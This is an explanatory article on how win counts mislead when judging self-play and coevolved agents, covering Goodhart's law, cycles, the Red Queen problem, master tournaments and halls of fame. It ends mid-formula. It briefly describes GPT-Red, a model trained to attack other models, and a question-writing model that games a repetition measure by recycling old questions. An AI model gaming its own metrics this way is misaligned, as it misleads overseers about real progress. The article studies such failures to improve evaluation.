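# Win Counts in the Evaluation of Self-Play and Coevolved Agents: How They Mislead and How Head-to-Head Tests Compare

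## Win counts, learning opponents and Goodhart's law

A win count is the number of games an agent wins or opponents it beats, and a win rate is that number as a share of the total. An agent here is any program that chooses its own moves, such as a chess engine, the controller of a simulated robot, or a language model that bargains with another one. Researchers have trained such agents against each other for decades, and they usually judge the results by counting wins. This kind of training helped produce well-known programs for backgammon, Go, chess, poker and StarCraft.

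However, a win depends on the loser as much as on the winner. In this kind of training the losers are also learning, and many are earlier versions or close relatives of the winner. An agent's win count can therefore rise because it plays better, or because its opponents are weaker, more numerous or easier to exploit.

### Training against opponents that also learn

Nim is small enough to show how the training works. Two players take turns removing one or more matches from a single row, and whoever takes the last match wins. Suppose one row has one match and the other has three. The first player can always win by removing two matches from the longer row. That leaves one match in each row, so the opponent has to take one and the first player takes the other.

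A program that does not know this can learn it through self-play, which *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines as interaction with copies or past versions of oneself. The program plays both sides, at first with random moves, and after each game a learning rule makes the winner's moves a little more likely. Developers often freeze one copy while the other learns to beat it and then swap the roles, as *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. Language models now also learn this way, according to the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

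Coevolution starts with a population of Nim programs. They play each other, the more successful ones leave more offspring with small random changes, and the offspring play the next round. Biologists use the word "coevolution" only for lineages that evolve in response to each other. Miconi (2007) points out in *The Road to Everywhere* that computer scientists use it more broadly, for any evolution in which contests between the evolving individuals decide their fitness. By that definition, self-play is a special case of coevolution, and Edwin de Jong treats it as one in *The challenge of accurate evaluation*.

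Neither self-play nor coevolution provides a fixed measure of skill. When a robot learns to cross an empty room, a researcher can compare its times from week one and week ten. If the robot has to catch another robot instead, its score depends on which robot it was chasing. *Global progress in competitive co-evolution* (2025) starts its discussion of measurement from this difference. The handbook chapter *Coevolutionary Principles* describes the algorithms as lacking an "explicit yardstick", which leaves them to select on combined results against other evolving individuals.

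Nim is an exception because its solution is known, so we can identify mistakes that a win count misses. Suppose the first player opens by removing the single match, which leaves a row of three. This is a mistake, because the opponent can take all three and win. But if the opponent only ever removes one match at a time, the first player takes the last two and wins every game, as it would with the correct opening. Once the opponent learns to take the whole row, the first player loses every game with the bad opening, although its own play has not changed.

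### The average win rate

Write p(i,j) for the chance that agent i beats opponent j, and q(j) for the share of the opponent pool that j makes up, so that the shares add up to one. The average win rate of agent i is

W(i) = Σⱼ q(j) · p(i,j)

which is simply the chance that i wins a game against an opponent drawn at random from the pool. It is a respectable quantity. *Measuring generalization performance in coevolutionary learning* defines how well a strategy generalises as its average performance against all test strategies, which is the same sum with equal shares. The difficulty lies in q.

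If an agent beats strong opponents 40% of the time and weak ones 90% of the time, its win rate is 50% in a pool with four strong opponents for every weak one. In a pool with four weak opponents for every strong one, its win rate is 80%.

Training changes both terms at once. To keep them apart, count every frozen version of an opponent as a separate j. Then p(i,j) changes only when agent i itself changes, and whatever the opponents learn appears as a shift of q from their old versions to their new ones. With a prime for the later date, the change in the win rate splits into two parts:

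W′(i) − W(i) = Σⱼ q′(j) · [p′(i,j) − p(i,j)] + Σⱼ [q′(j) − q(j)] · p(i,j)

The first sum is the effect of the agent's own learning, measured on the later pool. The second is the effect of changing the pool, which would be there even if the agent had learned nothing. Someone who has only the two win rates cannot tell how much of the change came from each, and a 60% win rate may mean quite different things in week one and week ten.

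Some systems change q on purpose. In Zhang and colleagues' general scheme, each round of training ends by recalculating how often to meet each opponent. OpenAI Five, a system for the team video game Dota 2, played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against past ones. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) explains that each win over a past version lowered that version's score, making it a less likely opponent, while a loss left the score unchanged. A pool managed this way gets harder as the agent improves, so the win rate can stay flat even when the agent is making real progress. If a population happens to fill up with weak opponents, the win rate can rise without any progress.

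### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". A better-known, shorter version opens *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024): "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Win rates are targets both during training, which pushes them up, and afterward, when a developer picks the agent with the highest one.

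In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four kinds of failure that the term "Goodhart's law" covers. In their setup, someone cares about a goal G but can see only a measure M, so they keep whatever scores above some threshold on M. Here, M is the win rate and G is skill against the opponents the agent will eventually meet.

In the regressional variant, M equals G plus random error, so the cases with the highest M tend to have lucky errors as well as high G. If 100 agents of equal strength each play 100 games at even odds against an outside opponent, the best record will be about 62 wins, and everything above 50 is luck. This is the mildest of the four variants, because selecting on M still raises G on average, though by less than M suggests, and replaying the winner's games removes the luck. But *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value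 alignment* shows that when the errors have a thicker tail than the goal, so that extreme errors are relatively common, a higher M goes with a lower G among the top scorers. Luck over a fixed number of games doesn't have such a thick tail, so if more wins go with less strength at the top of a win table, the choice of opponents is the more likely cause.

Extremal failure happens when selection pushes M into a range where the relation between M and G no longer holds. Among ordinary agents, those with more wins may well be the better players, but an agent that wins 99% of its games may have found one trap that every opponent in the pool falls into. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls extremal failure harder to anticipate than regressional failure, because behaviour changes sharply rather than gradually.

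In the causal variant of Goodhart's law, the person using a measure changes the conditions that made it informative. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a planner who uses a map of wind speeds to place windmills and builds so many that they slow the wind. Similarly, a developer who drops the hardest opponents from the pool raises the agents' win rates without improving their play. Training on match results can unintentionally have the same effect, because it changes the opponents as well as the agent.

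The adversarial variant of Goodhart's law requires a second party with its own goals. For example, an entrant who knows that total wins will decide a tournament can submit a second program designed to lose to the first.

### Transitive results and cycles

How much the pool matters depends on whether results are transitive, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C. Rock-paper-scissors is the standard counterexample, because paper beats rock and scissors beat paper, but rock beats scissors. Agents with results like these form a cycle.

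When strategies beat each other in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, which one has the highest win rate depends on the mix of opponents in the pool. If a tie counts as half a win, then in a pool of 60% scissors, 20% paper and 20% rock, rock scores 70%, scissors 50% and paper 30%. If the scissors players then learn to play paper, the pool becomes 80% paper and 20% rock, and rock's win rate drops to 10% even though the rock players haven't changed how they play.

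Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, define a transitive game more strictly than as one without cycles. Each agent must have a rating, and the result between any two agents must equal the difference in their ratings. Under that condition, or the looser one that the chance of winning rises with the difference, the better agent does better against every opponent, so results against any fixed pool rank the agents correctly. The absence of cycles alone does not guarantee a correct ranking. *Manipulating the Distributions of Experience used for Self-Play Learning in Expert Iteration* (2020) points out that an agent B that loses to A can still have the highest average result by exploiting the weakest agent, C, more aggressively.

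Few games are purely transitive or purely cyclic. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every game of the kind they study is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part, and they expect cycles to be common when players move at the same time or hide information, as in poker and StarCraft. Cycles also occur among trained agents. In simulated two-a-side football, *Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (2019) reports that team A won or drew 59.7% of its games against B, B 71.1% against C, and C 65.3% against A. These figures include draws, so they overstate how often each team won, but no ordering of the three teams fits them well.

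A small test can miss a cycle. Someone who has only seen rock and paper will conclude that paper is the better move. Balduzzi and colleagues note that an agent that seems outclassed may always belong to a cycle whose other members have not been found yet.

### Local, historical and global progress

Self-play in rock-paper-scissors can cycle forever from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, with each new agent beating the one before it. Whether this counts as progress depends on which opponents are used to measure it, and Miconi names three kinds of progress accordingly. An agent makes local progress if it does better than its ancestors against the current opponents, historical progress if it does better than they do against all opponents met so far, and global progress if it does better than they do against all possible opponents.

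An agent that switches from paper to scissors in rock-paper-scissors makes local progress if its current opponent plays paper, because scissors wins and paper only ties. If its opponents so far have played rock and paper equally often, the switch is a historical step back, because scissors scores 50% against them and paper scores 75%, counting a tie as half a win. Against an equal mix of all three moves, both score 50%, so there is no global progress.

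Selection directly produces only local progress. Developers can force historical progress by keeping past champions as opponents, in an archive known as a hall of fame. They usually want global progress, but Miconi sees no comparable way to force it, since that would require knowing opponents that nobody has met. Historical progress does not necessarily bring global progress. Miconi and Channon, in *Analysing co-evolution among artificial 3D creatures*, describe a predator-prey experiment by Stefano Nolfi and Dario Floreano. Individuals evolved against a hall of fame were better at beating their own ancestors than individuals evolved without one, yet in some circumstances they lost to the individuals evolved without one.

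In a small version of Nim, one could test an agent against every possible opponent. De Jong counts 144 strategies for the version with rows of one and three, but many of them always produce the same results, so the first player faces only nine distinct opponents. Chess has too many strategies to list, so the usual substitute is to test the agent against opponents from separate training runs, which it has never played. *Global progress in competitive co-evolution* estimates global progress in this way.

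### Three questions behind one number

People who quote a win rate may want to know whether training improved the agent, which of several agents to choose, or whether anyone can beat the agent they have. *A Comparison of Evaluation Methods in Coevolution* (2019) urges designers to decide what would count as a solution before they build anything. The advice also applies to evaluators, because each of these questions needs a different test.

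Testing whether training helped requires a fixed q, so the old and new versions should play the same frozen opponents, preferably including some that neither trained against. A master tournament, in which the champions of all generations play each other, partly meets this requirement, but all its opponents come from a single run.

Earlier versions may be irrelevant when choosing between two finished agents. One can play the candidates against each other, as the dominance tournament does with each new champion and its recorded predecessors, or compare their results against the opponents they will face. The two methods can favor different agents. In the board game Diplomacy, *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020) found that BRBot scored higher than SearchBot against a third agent, Blueprint, but SearchBot did better when the two met. A developer should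 therefore choose BRBot for a field of Blueprints but not for matches against BRBot.

Whether anyone can beat an agent depends on its worst opponent, which an average can hide. To test for this, researchers can search for that opponent, for instance by training one specially, and measure how much the agent loses to it. This loss is the agent's exploitability. The Diplomacy researchers ran such tests alongside their games against people because they reasoned that human players would adapt to a strong bot over time. They trained a new agent to exploit theirs and also had experts play repeatedly against six copies of the original agent. An agent that does well on such a test may still win little. For example, a player that picks rock, paper or scissors at random, with equal chances, cannot be exploited, but it can expect only to break even against any opponent.

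## Reading the win rate seen during training

Most developers first see the agent's win rate against its current training opponents. Measuring it requires no extra games, because those games are already part of training. In pure self-play, however, the agent plays an exact copy of itself, so it always scores 50%, provided a draw counts as half a win and the copies take turns moving first. Two perfect Nim players score 50% against each other, and so do two players who move at random.

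### The Red Queen problem

The win rate can move when two separate sides train against each other, for example a population of pursuers and a population of evaders. To see what moves it, assume for now that results are transitive and that a single number s describes each side's skill. The chance P that side A beats side B then depends only on the gap between them:

P = f(s(A) − s(B))

Here f rises with the gap and equals one half when the gap is zero. Writing f′ for the slope of f, the win rate changes over time at the rate

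dP/dt = f′(s(A) − s(B)) · (ds(A)/dt − ds(B)/dt)

If both sides gain skill equally fast, or lose it equally fast, the last bracket is zero and the curve is flat. A's win rate rises when A learns faster than B, but also when A's skill stays the same and B's declines. The height of the curve therefore shows which side is ahead, and its direction shows which side is gaining, but neither shows how good the two sides are in absolute terms.

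Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller described this problem in 1995, in work on simulated pursuers and evaders, and named it after the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to keep running to stay in the same place. The biologist Leigh Van Valen had used the same character in 1973 to explain why groups of species go extinct at a constant rate. However well a species adapts, its competitors and enemies adapt too. Cliff and Miller addressed the problem by testing the best agents of each generation against opponents from earlier ones.

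Cartlidge and Bullock (2004), in *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots*, describe graphs of success against current opponents as "effectively meaningless" because they don't show whether the two sides are progressing, cycling or drifting at random. *Governing Strategic Dynamics* (2025) traces several failures of coevolution to one cause, a scale of measurement that drifts with the opponents. As a remedy, it includes a persistent reference strategy in every generation's evaluation.

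### When both sides improve

When two language models train against each other, the win rate can stay flat even as they improve. *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) started with two copies of a model. One, the Challenger, learned to write mathematics questions, and the other, the Solver, learned to answer them. The Solver's pass rate on new questions serves as the win rate.

A question that is far too easy or hard teaches the Solver little, so the Challenger's reward was highest when the most common answer made up half of the Solver's attempts at a question. After training, Li and colleagues sampled 200 questions from each of the five rounds, gave them to every version of the Solver, and graded the responses against GPT-4o's answers.

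| Solver | Questions written for this version | Questions from round 1 | Questions from round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.5% | 47.5% | 39.0% |
| After round 1 | 50.5% | 55.0% | 41.0% |
| After round 2 | 49.5% | 57.5% | 39.5% |
| After round 3 | 48.0% | 58.5% | 43.0% |
| After round 4 | 47.0% | 58.0% | 47.0% |
| After round 5 | – | 60.5% | 50.5% |

The Solver improved over four rounds, although its pass rate on the questions written for it does not show this. It gained 13 percentage points on the fixed set from round 1 and 11.5 on the fixed set from round 5, and its average on seven outside mathematics benchmarks rose from 42.6 to 52.6. With 200 questions per set, chance alone can shift a pass rate by three or four points, so the small differences between neighbouring rows mean little, but the overall gains are too large to be due to chance.

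The flat column is also the intended result of the Challenger's reward. A successful Challenger keeps the pass rate near one half by matching the difficulty of its questions to the Solver's ability.

OpenAI met a similar problem when training GPT-Red, a language model that looks for security weaknesses in other models while those models learn to resist it. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) plotted the attacker's success rate against one defender during a controlled run. The rate dipped each time the defender adapted and recovered when the attacker found a new approach. The researchers took the dips as a sign of healthy learning, but a cycle would also produce dips if the attacker went back to old methods once the defender had forgotten how to stop them.

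Two other measurements are stronger evidence of progress. Wallace and colleagues tested the defender on evaluations kept out of training, and its robustness rose almost steadily, ending higher than that of defenders trained against attackers that did not learn. They also saved copies of both sides at intervals and matched each saved attacker with earlier and later defenders. Later attackers did better against nearly all the defenders. If the two sides had been cycling, some late attackers would probably have failed against earlier defenders.

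These saved opponents all came from a single run, but OpenAI also tested the final GPT-Red on models and tasks outside its training.

### When both sides cycle

Cartlidge and Bullock studied cycling by evolving two populations of 20 agents that played rock-paper-scissors. Each agent was a set of three whole numbers, adding up to 100, that gave its percentage chances of playing rock, paper and scissors. In every generation, each agent played ten rounds against every agent in the other population. The highest scorer in a random group of five left offspring, whose numbers were occasionally changed at random.

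Over 256 generations, the two populations cycled through the three moves as each adapted to the other. When the best agents in population B mostly played rock, the best in population A soon switched to paper, which then favored scissors in B. After about 40 generations, B was back at rock. If the two sides take strict turns switching, the lead changes six times per cycle, so A's win rate swings above and below 50% without any trend. A developer who looks at a short stretch may see only a rise. Averaged over the full 40 generations, the swings cancel out, and the win rate looks as flat as it would if both sides were improving at the same pace.

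Language models can repeat themselves in a similar way. Li and colleagues developed R-Diverse because an earlier system of the same type, R-Zero, improved for a few rounds and then got worse. R-Zero's Challenger loses reward for writing similar questions within one batch, but it keeps no record of earlier rounds, so it can repeat old questions without penalty. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o compare new questions with earlier ones, and the share it judged equivalent rose from 71% to 84% during training. The repetition penalty fell over the same period, so by R-Zero's own measure the questions were becoming more varied.

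Li and colleagues tested R-Zero with two models. The smaller model's average on the mathematics benchmarks peaked at 49.1 after the third round and fell to 42.9 by the fifth, close to its starting score. The larger model's average fell only from 54.7 to 53.1. R-Zero rewards its Challenger for hitting the same 50% target as R-Diverse, so the Solver's pass rate on new questions could have stayed near 50% during the decline.

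It is less certain how much of the decline came from repetition. R-Diverse adds a memory of past questions, and without this memory its final average on the smaller model dropped from 52.6 to 49.6. It also compares questions by the steps needed to solve them, while R-Zero compares their wording. Removing only this feature lowered the average by 2.1 points. Both changes evidently help, but each accounts for only part of the almost ten-point gap between the two systems after five rounds. The two changes may work best together, or something else in R-Zero may also have gone wrong.

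### The numbers game

In rock-paper-scissors, no pure move is better than another, so cycling through them at least doesn't make the agents worse. Watson and Pollack (2001), in *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate*, designed three "number games" in which agents can have a true quality separate from their match results. In one, an agent is a pair of numbers, and higher numbers are better. A match compares two agents on the coordinate where they differ least, and the one with the higher number there wins.

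Take the agents a = (1, 6), b = (4, 5) and c = (2, 4).

- a and b differ by 3 on the first coordinate and by 1 on the second. The second decides, and a wins by 6 to 5.
- b and c differ by 2 on the first and by 1 on the second. The second decides again, and b wins by 5 to 4.
- c and a differ by 1 on the first and by 2 on the second. This time the first decides, and c wins by 2 to 1.

The three agents form a cycle, so each wins one of its two matches. If true quality is the sum of an agent's two numbers, b has 9, a has 7 and c has 6. A developer who started with b and switched to a and then to c, because each beat the one before it, would have recorded two wins and ended up with the worst agent.

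The rule of this game makes such losses systematic. Suppose a random change raises one of an agent's numbers by g and lowers the other by h. If g is smaller than h, the raised number decides the match, so the new agent beats the old one even though its total has fallen. If g is larger than h, the lowered number decides the match, so the new agent loses even though its total has risen. Among such changes, selection by wins therefore keeps exactly those that reduce the total.

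The agent (12, 9) beats (11, 11) on the first coordinate, and (10, 10) then beats (12, 9) on the second, so two wins in a row have lowered both numbers by one. After 20 straight wins in this pattern, the agent has gone from (11, 11) to (1, 1) and would lose to the agent it started from. Changes that raise both numbers also win, so a population doesn't have to decline. But a record in which every new agent beats the last one is equally consistent with decline and steady progress.

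Watson and Pollack distinguish an agent's perceived performance, its results against the others in the population, from its performance on an external measure. They found that a population can repeatedly pass through the same strategies while each step looks like an improvement. They also found that the gap between perceived and external performance, or strategies with several dimensions, can be enough to make coevolution oscillate or fail even without cyclic results.

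*Coevolutionary intransitivity in games* (2015) also uses a number game to compare the two measures. Results against current opponents usually overestimate or underestimate true quality. The size of the error changes during the run, so a simple correction, such as subtracting a constant from every win rate, would not work.

These games are artificial, with rules chosen to produce such failures. They prove that win rates and quality can move in opposite directions, but they don't establish how often this happens in games people care about.

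### Tron agents against people

Tron is a video game in which both players leave a wall behind them as they move, and whoever hits a wall first loses. In *Test Against Humans*, Funes tested whether Tron agents that did well against each other would also do well against people. His main population of agents played people over the internet, while a second group evolved for 600 generations without human opponents.

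Funes took ten agents from the second group, each the best of its own generation, between generations 354 and 570. He chose them for their different results against a common set of test opponents, which they beat between 10% and 96.7% of the time. He then put the ten into the main population and ran that generation longer than usual to measure their results against people accurately. Agents in the main population could not choose whom they played, and *From the Red Queen Effect to Statistical Fitness* explains that this makes players hard to compare directly. Funes therefore used a statistical rating, which also showed what share of the other rated agents each of the ten outperformed.

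Agents from later generations did not do better against people, as they should have if coevolution had kept improving them. The three with the highest ratings came from generations 387, 410 and 354, and each outperformed about 80% of the other agents. The three latest, from generations 535, 541 and 570, outperformed 77%, 71% and 60%. Across all ten agents, the rank correlation between generation and rating is about −0.1, or practically none. The agent from generation 360 outperformed only 0.1% of the others, although it too had been the best of its generation.

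Funes concludes that the population was wandering through a range of strategies unlike those people use, finding both good and bad players along the way. Ten agents from a single group are a small sample, and choosing them for their different results probably exaggerated the contrasts. All ten also come from well after generation 100, when, according to Funes, results on the test opponents had stopped improving. The experiment therefore shows that the best agents of different generations could vary greatly in skill during the hundreds of generations after that point, but not that the first hundred generations were wasted.

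Results against a fixed set of common test opponents didn't predict the ratings well either. The agent from generation 387 beat only 46.7% of these opponents but had the highest rating against people, while the agent from generation 535 beat 96.7% and came fourth.

### When opponents get worse or lose every game

As the formula above shows, a side's win rate also rises if its opponents get worse. They might forget how to answer a strategy they haven't met for a while, or random changes might damage them faster than selection can repair them.

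When one side wins every game, it has sometimes found a strategy that nobody can counter. But often a counter exists and the losing side has not found it yet. Cartlidge and Bullock use the term "disengagement" for when one population is so far ahead that selection can no longer favor the better opponents over the worse ones.

For example, suppose 20 evaders all get caught in every game. Some may be much closer than others to a strategy that works, but they all score zero, so their scores give the program no basis for choosing parents. The same is true of the pursuers, which all score 100%. Both sides then drift at random while the win rate stays at its limit.

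This drift tends to make good agents worse. *Caring versus Sharing* (Cartlidge and Bullock, 2003) uses a test problem called Counting Ones, in which agents are strings of zeros and ones and more ones are better. If a string of 100 digits has 90 ones, flipping a random digit removes a one nine times out of ten. Without selection, the string will drift down to about 50 ones. The stronger population can lose much of its quality this way and still win every game, as long as its opponents remain weaker.

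Cartlidge and Bullock's remedy comes from biology, where a parasite that kills its hosts too quickly can harm itself. They reduced the pressure on the stronger side to win as much as possible, which lessened disengagement on Counting Ones. The 50% target in R-Zero and R-Diverse has a similar effect. Both systems train the Solver by comparing the rewards for several answers to the same question. If all the answers earn the same reward, the Solver learns nothing from them. The target steers the Challenger away from such questions, but it also leaves little information in the pass rate.

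### What the training curve can still show

Bader-Natal and Pollack state in *A Population-Differential Method of Monitoring Success and Failure in Coevolution* that results from different generations are comparable only if one of the two sides is held constant. If an agent's win rate against a frozen opponent rises from 40% to 70%, over enough games to rule out luck, the agent has improved against that opponent.

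However, the improvement may be narrow. When Wallace and colleagues trained only the attacker, it improved mainly against the defender it trained against and did worse against others. The developer also has to start a new win-rate curve once the frozen side starts learning again.

Other training records can provide indirect evidence. *Absolute or Relative Fitness* mentions game length as one indicator for Tron, since games between skilled players should last longer, but calls it inconclusive. Two agents that just avoid each other would also play long games.

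When two separate sides are training, a sudden drop in one side's win rate is worth investigating. Either the losing side has collapsed, perhaps because of a fault in its training, or its opponents have found a strategy it cannot counter. Playing both sides against a few saved opponents can distinguish these explanations, because a collapsed agent will also lose to opponents it used to beat. In self-play against an exact copy, the win rate does not show a collapse, because both copies collapse together and still score 50%. Developers who train this way need to test against at least one older version to notice a collapse.

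Disengagement is the easiest failure to see in a training curve. If the win rate stays near 0% or 100% for many generations, the games no longer provide much information for selection. Developers should also check the spread of scores within each population, because an average of 95% can come from agents that all win about 95% of their games or from a mixture of perfect and mediocre ones. For a related reason, Bader-Natal and Pollack argue against keeping only the best agent of each generation, since its results show little about the rest of the population. If all scores on one side are nearly identical and close to 0% or 100%, more training against the same opponents is unlikely to help, and the developer can bring in weaker or stronger ones.

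## Choosing the opponents for the test

Freezing the test opponents keeps the pool from changing, but the meaning of a win still depends on which opponents are in the pool. Opponents saved during training require no extra training, although the agent or its ancestors may have trained against them. Opponents from separate training runs are new to the agent, but each extra run can take as much computation as the first. Some games also have programs written by people, and a computer can generate random opponents for almost any game.

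### Past generations

A win over an opponent from an earlier generation shows that the agent has not lost the ability to beat it. Cliff and Miller tested for this with CIAO plots, short for "current individual against ancestral opponents". In an experiment with predators and prey, the evaluator plays the champion of each predator generation against the prey champions of all earlier generations and marks every win as a coloured dot in a grid. The prey get their own grid. Each grid is a triangle because later champions have more past opponents. If one side has made steady historical progress, its triangle is one solid colour.

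Cycling produces stripes instead. In *Co-evolving predator and prey robots*, Nolfi and Floreano ran ten simulated experiments with small wheeled robots in a square arena. The predator had a camera, while the prey had twice the predator's top speed but could sense it only from a few centimetres away. Each side had a population of 100 that evolved for 100 generations, and each individual played the opposing champions from the previous ten generations. The predator won if it touched the prey before time ran out, and otherwise the prey won.

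Predators kept switching between chasing the prey and waiting for it to come close, and prey kept switching between hiding near a wall and moving fast. Chasing works against prey that hide but not against fast prey, which outrun the predator. Waiting works against fast prey but never catches prey that hide. In the best of the ten runs, the prey began moving fast in generation 21, stopped 15 generations later, and started again in generations 58 and 98. A predator that waits should therefore catch the prey champions of some past periods and miss those of others, however late in the run it evolved.

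### Reading a master tournament

The master tournament, which Nolfi and Floreano devised as a variant of the CIAO test, adds matches against champions of later generations. The invented example below covers only five generations. W means the predator caught the prey, and L means the prey escaped.

| | Prey 1 | Prey 2 | Prey 3 | Prey 4 | Prey 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predator 1 | W | L | L | L | L |
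| Predator 2 | W | W | L | L | L |
| Predator 3 | W | W | W | L | L |
| Predator 4 | L | L | W | W | L |
| Predator 5 | W | W | W | W | W |

The diagonal from top left to bottom right shows the matches between champions of the same generation, which are the closest to what a training curve records. The predators win all five, so the curve would show nothing unusual. The cells below the diagonal are the predators' CIAO plot, and those above it are the prey's. If both sides had made steady progress, the predators would win every match below the diagonal and lose every match above it.

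An ability that the predators have lost appears as a W followed by an L down a column. For example, predator 3 caught prey 1 and 2, but predator 4 did not. A defence that the prey have lost appears as an L followed by a W along a row. Prey 1 and 2 escaped predator 4, but prey 3 and 4 did not, so the prey once had a defence against this predator and lost it before the predator evolved.

Adding up each row hides these losses. Predators 2 and 4 each have two wins, but they beat entirely different prey. Bader-Natal and Pollack object to averaging each generation's results because it makes cycles hard to see.

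In the best run of Nolfi and Floreano's experiment, wins and losses were spread about evenly over both halves of the square. Averaged over all ten runs, champions from late generations did no better against the full set of opponents than champions from early ones.

CIAO plots do not show how agents perform against later opponents. An agent cannot have trained against opponents that did not yet exist, so *Global progress in competitive co-evolution* treats improvement against them as an indication of global progress. It is only an indication, because the later opponents descend from ones that the agent or its ancestors met.

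Miconi and Channon used a master tournament to find out how abilities get lost. They evolved two populations of simulated block creatures that compete for a cube. A creature's score is how much closer it ends up to the cube than its opponent. In one run, a champion of population 2 from around generation 110 could beat every sampled champion from population 1, past and future. But selection soon replaced it with a creature that scored even higher against the current opponent. Population 1 then evolved a counter to the new creature and took the lead, although the discarded champion would have beaten that counter too.

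In other cases the loss began on the opposing side. When a new type of creature appeared in population 1, the usual champions of population 2 did badly against it, and a mediocre creature that happened to do slightly less badly became champion. This new champion then lost to many opponents that earlier champions had beaten. The tournament also shows when evolution has settled on one type, because successive champions then beat the same opponents and their columns look nearly the same.

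A full master tournament with 500 generations on each side requires 250,000 matches. Miconi and Channon played only every tenth champion, which cut this to 2,500. Their sample can miss a loss that lasts a few generations, but it still shows the longer trends. Even a moderate number of generations becomes a problem when each match needs many games. *Competitive Coevolution through Evolutionary Complexification* (2011) calls the method impractical for its robot duels, in which comparing two champions took 288 games. Win totals can also mislead, since a champion with 499 wins may lose to one with 498.

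### Champions and the rest of the population

Both CIAO plots and master tournaments test only champions. Bader-Natal and Pollack object that the results then depend on how the researcher defines the best agent. A common rule picks the individual that does best against the last champion of the other side. Other definitions are equally plausible, and some coevolutionary algorithms keep a set of agents, each of which does better than the others against at least some opponents, instead of looking for a single best agent.

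Each of Miconi and Channon's mediocre champions became champion because of its result against one opponent, so a sudden drop in the master tournament doesn't necessarily mean that the whole population got worse. Better all-round creatures may still have been alive in the same generation. One excellent champion can also hide the decline of all the others.

Bader-Natal and Pollack instead save entire generations. Each cell of the table is then the average result of all agents in one generation against all opponents in another. This requires many more matches. With 100 generations and 100 agents on each side, as in Nolfi and Floreano's experiment, a test of champions takes about 30,000 matches, including those needed to pick the champions, while testing all agents takes 100 million. Saving only every tenth generation reduces this to one million, and testing each generation only against the ten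 opposing generations that are most recent at that point reduces it to 19 million.

To summarise such a table, Bader-Natal and Pollack compare the newest population with the oldest one still in memory by testing both against all the saved opponents. If the newest does better, the population has improved over that period. This ignores short-term ups and downs, but the result depends on how far back the memory goes. If the population goes through a regular cycle of 40 generations, for example, a comparison over 40 generations will show no change, while one over 20 generations may show a large gain or loss.

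### The hall of fame

Rosin and Belew proposed the hall of fame in 1997 to stop agents from forgetting how to beat earlier opponents. An agent trained against a hall of fame should do well against its past opponents, so its wins over them are weak evidence of how it will do against other opponents.

Nolfi and Floreano repeated their experiment with hall-of-fame training, in which training opponents are picked at random from all earlier generations instead of only the last ten. In the master tournament, the champions improved steadily and finished close to the best possible result. They then took the best predator and the best prey from each of the ten new runs and played them against their counterparts from the ten original runs. The robots with hall-of-fame training tended to be better, but by less than the master tournaments had suggested.

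In a further pair of experiments, the prey also had a camera, so it could improve its escape instead of switching strategies. Both sides now made progress without a hall of fame. Adding one further improved the results in the master tournament, especially for the prey. But when robots evolved with the hall of fame met robots evolved without it, those evolved without it tended to do better, although results varied widely between runs and the hall-of-fame predators caught the ordinary prey more often than they caught the hall-of-fame prey. The master tournament favored the hall of fame in both pairs of experiments, but matches between the groups did not clearly favor it in either.

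One possible reason is that old opponents outnumber recent ones. By generation 100, only about one in ten opponents picked from the hall of fame comes from the last ten generations, so agents are under less pressure to counter new strategies. Simione and Nolfi (2019), in *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution*, add that an archive from a single run may contain only a few distinct types of opponent. Agents can specialise in beating those types and do poorly against others.

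### Champions of independent runs

Miconi and Channon compare testing an agent against opponents from its own run to testing a machine-learning system on its training data, so they also played the champions of two runs against each other. They sampled 200 champions from four populations and played each one against the 150 from the other three. Two champions from around generations 340 and 360 of one population beat nearly all of their opponents.

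These two had also beaten every opponent in their own run. But so had several other champions of the same population, and those did much worse once the second run's creatures joined the test. One population from the second run had three champions with perfect records in their own run, yet it did worse against the wider field than a population from the first run that had no such champions. A perfect record can evidently come from an easy set of opponents.

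A win over champions of independent runs proves more than a win over the agent's own ancestors, because it shows that the agent's skill does not depend on the history of its own run. However, independent runs usually share a simulator, a learning method and a type of agent, so their agents may have the same blind spots.

### Comparing four training methods

In 2025, Nolfi and Pagliuca used independent runs to compare four ways of choosing training opponents. They simulated larger predator and prey robots in an arena three metres wide and ran each method ten times. Each of the 40 runs lasted 75 billion simulation steps, so that no method had an advantage in computing time.

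- Archive picks training opponents at random from a hall of fame.
- Maxsolve limits the size of the archive by dropping agents that do no better than another archived agent against the opponents of any period. It worked best with up to 25,000 agents.
- Ten-population Archive evolves ten populations that share one archive, so its opponents are more varied.
- Generalist uses no archive. It keeps 80 agents on each side, trains copies of ten of them against some of the opponents, and then tests these copies against all 80. An agent that has improved only against its training opponents will probably fail this test, and the algorithm discards it.

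Simione and Nolfi had introduced Generalist in an earlier experiment with five runs per method. They found no sign of historical or global progress under ordinary coevolution, even after 150,000 generations. With Generalist, the final predators scored about 0.25 against the prey of their own time but 0.6 against prey from generation 10,000. Much of the predators' improvement therefore did not show in their results against current opponents.

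These scores are not win rates. A predator's score is the share of the time limit that remains when it catches the prey, and the prey gets the rest:

F(predator) = (1000 − capture step) / 1000

F(prey) = 1 − F(predator)

A predator that catches the prey halfway through scores 0.5, and one that catches it on the last step scores zero. The prey can therefore score above 0.5 even if the predator catches it in every game.

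To compare two methods, Nolfi and Pagliuca chose a predator and a prey champion from the last 40 generations of each run and calculated a cross-test value. Write A¹ for the ten agents from method 1, and O¹ and O² for the ten opponents from methods 1 and 2. The value is the average, over the agents i and the opponents j, of

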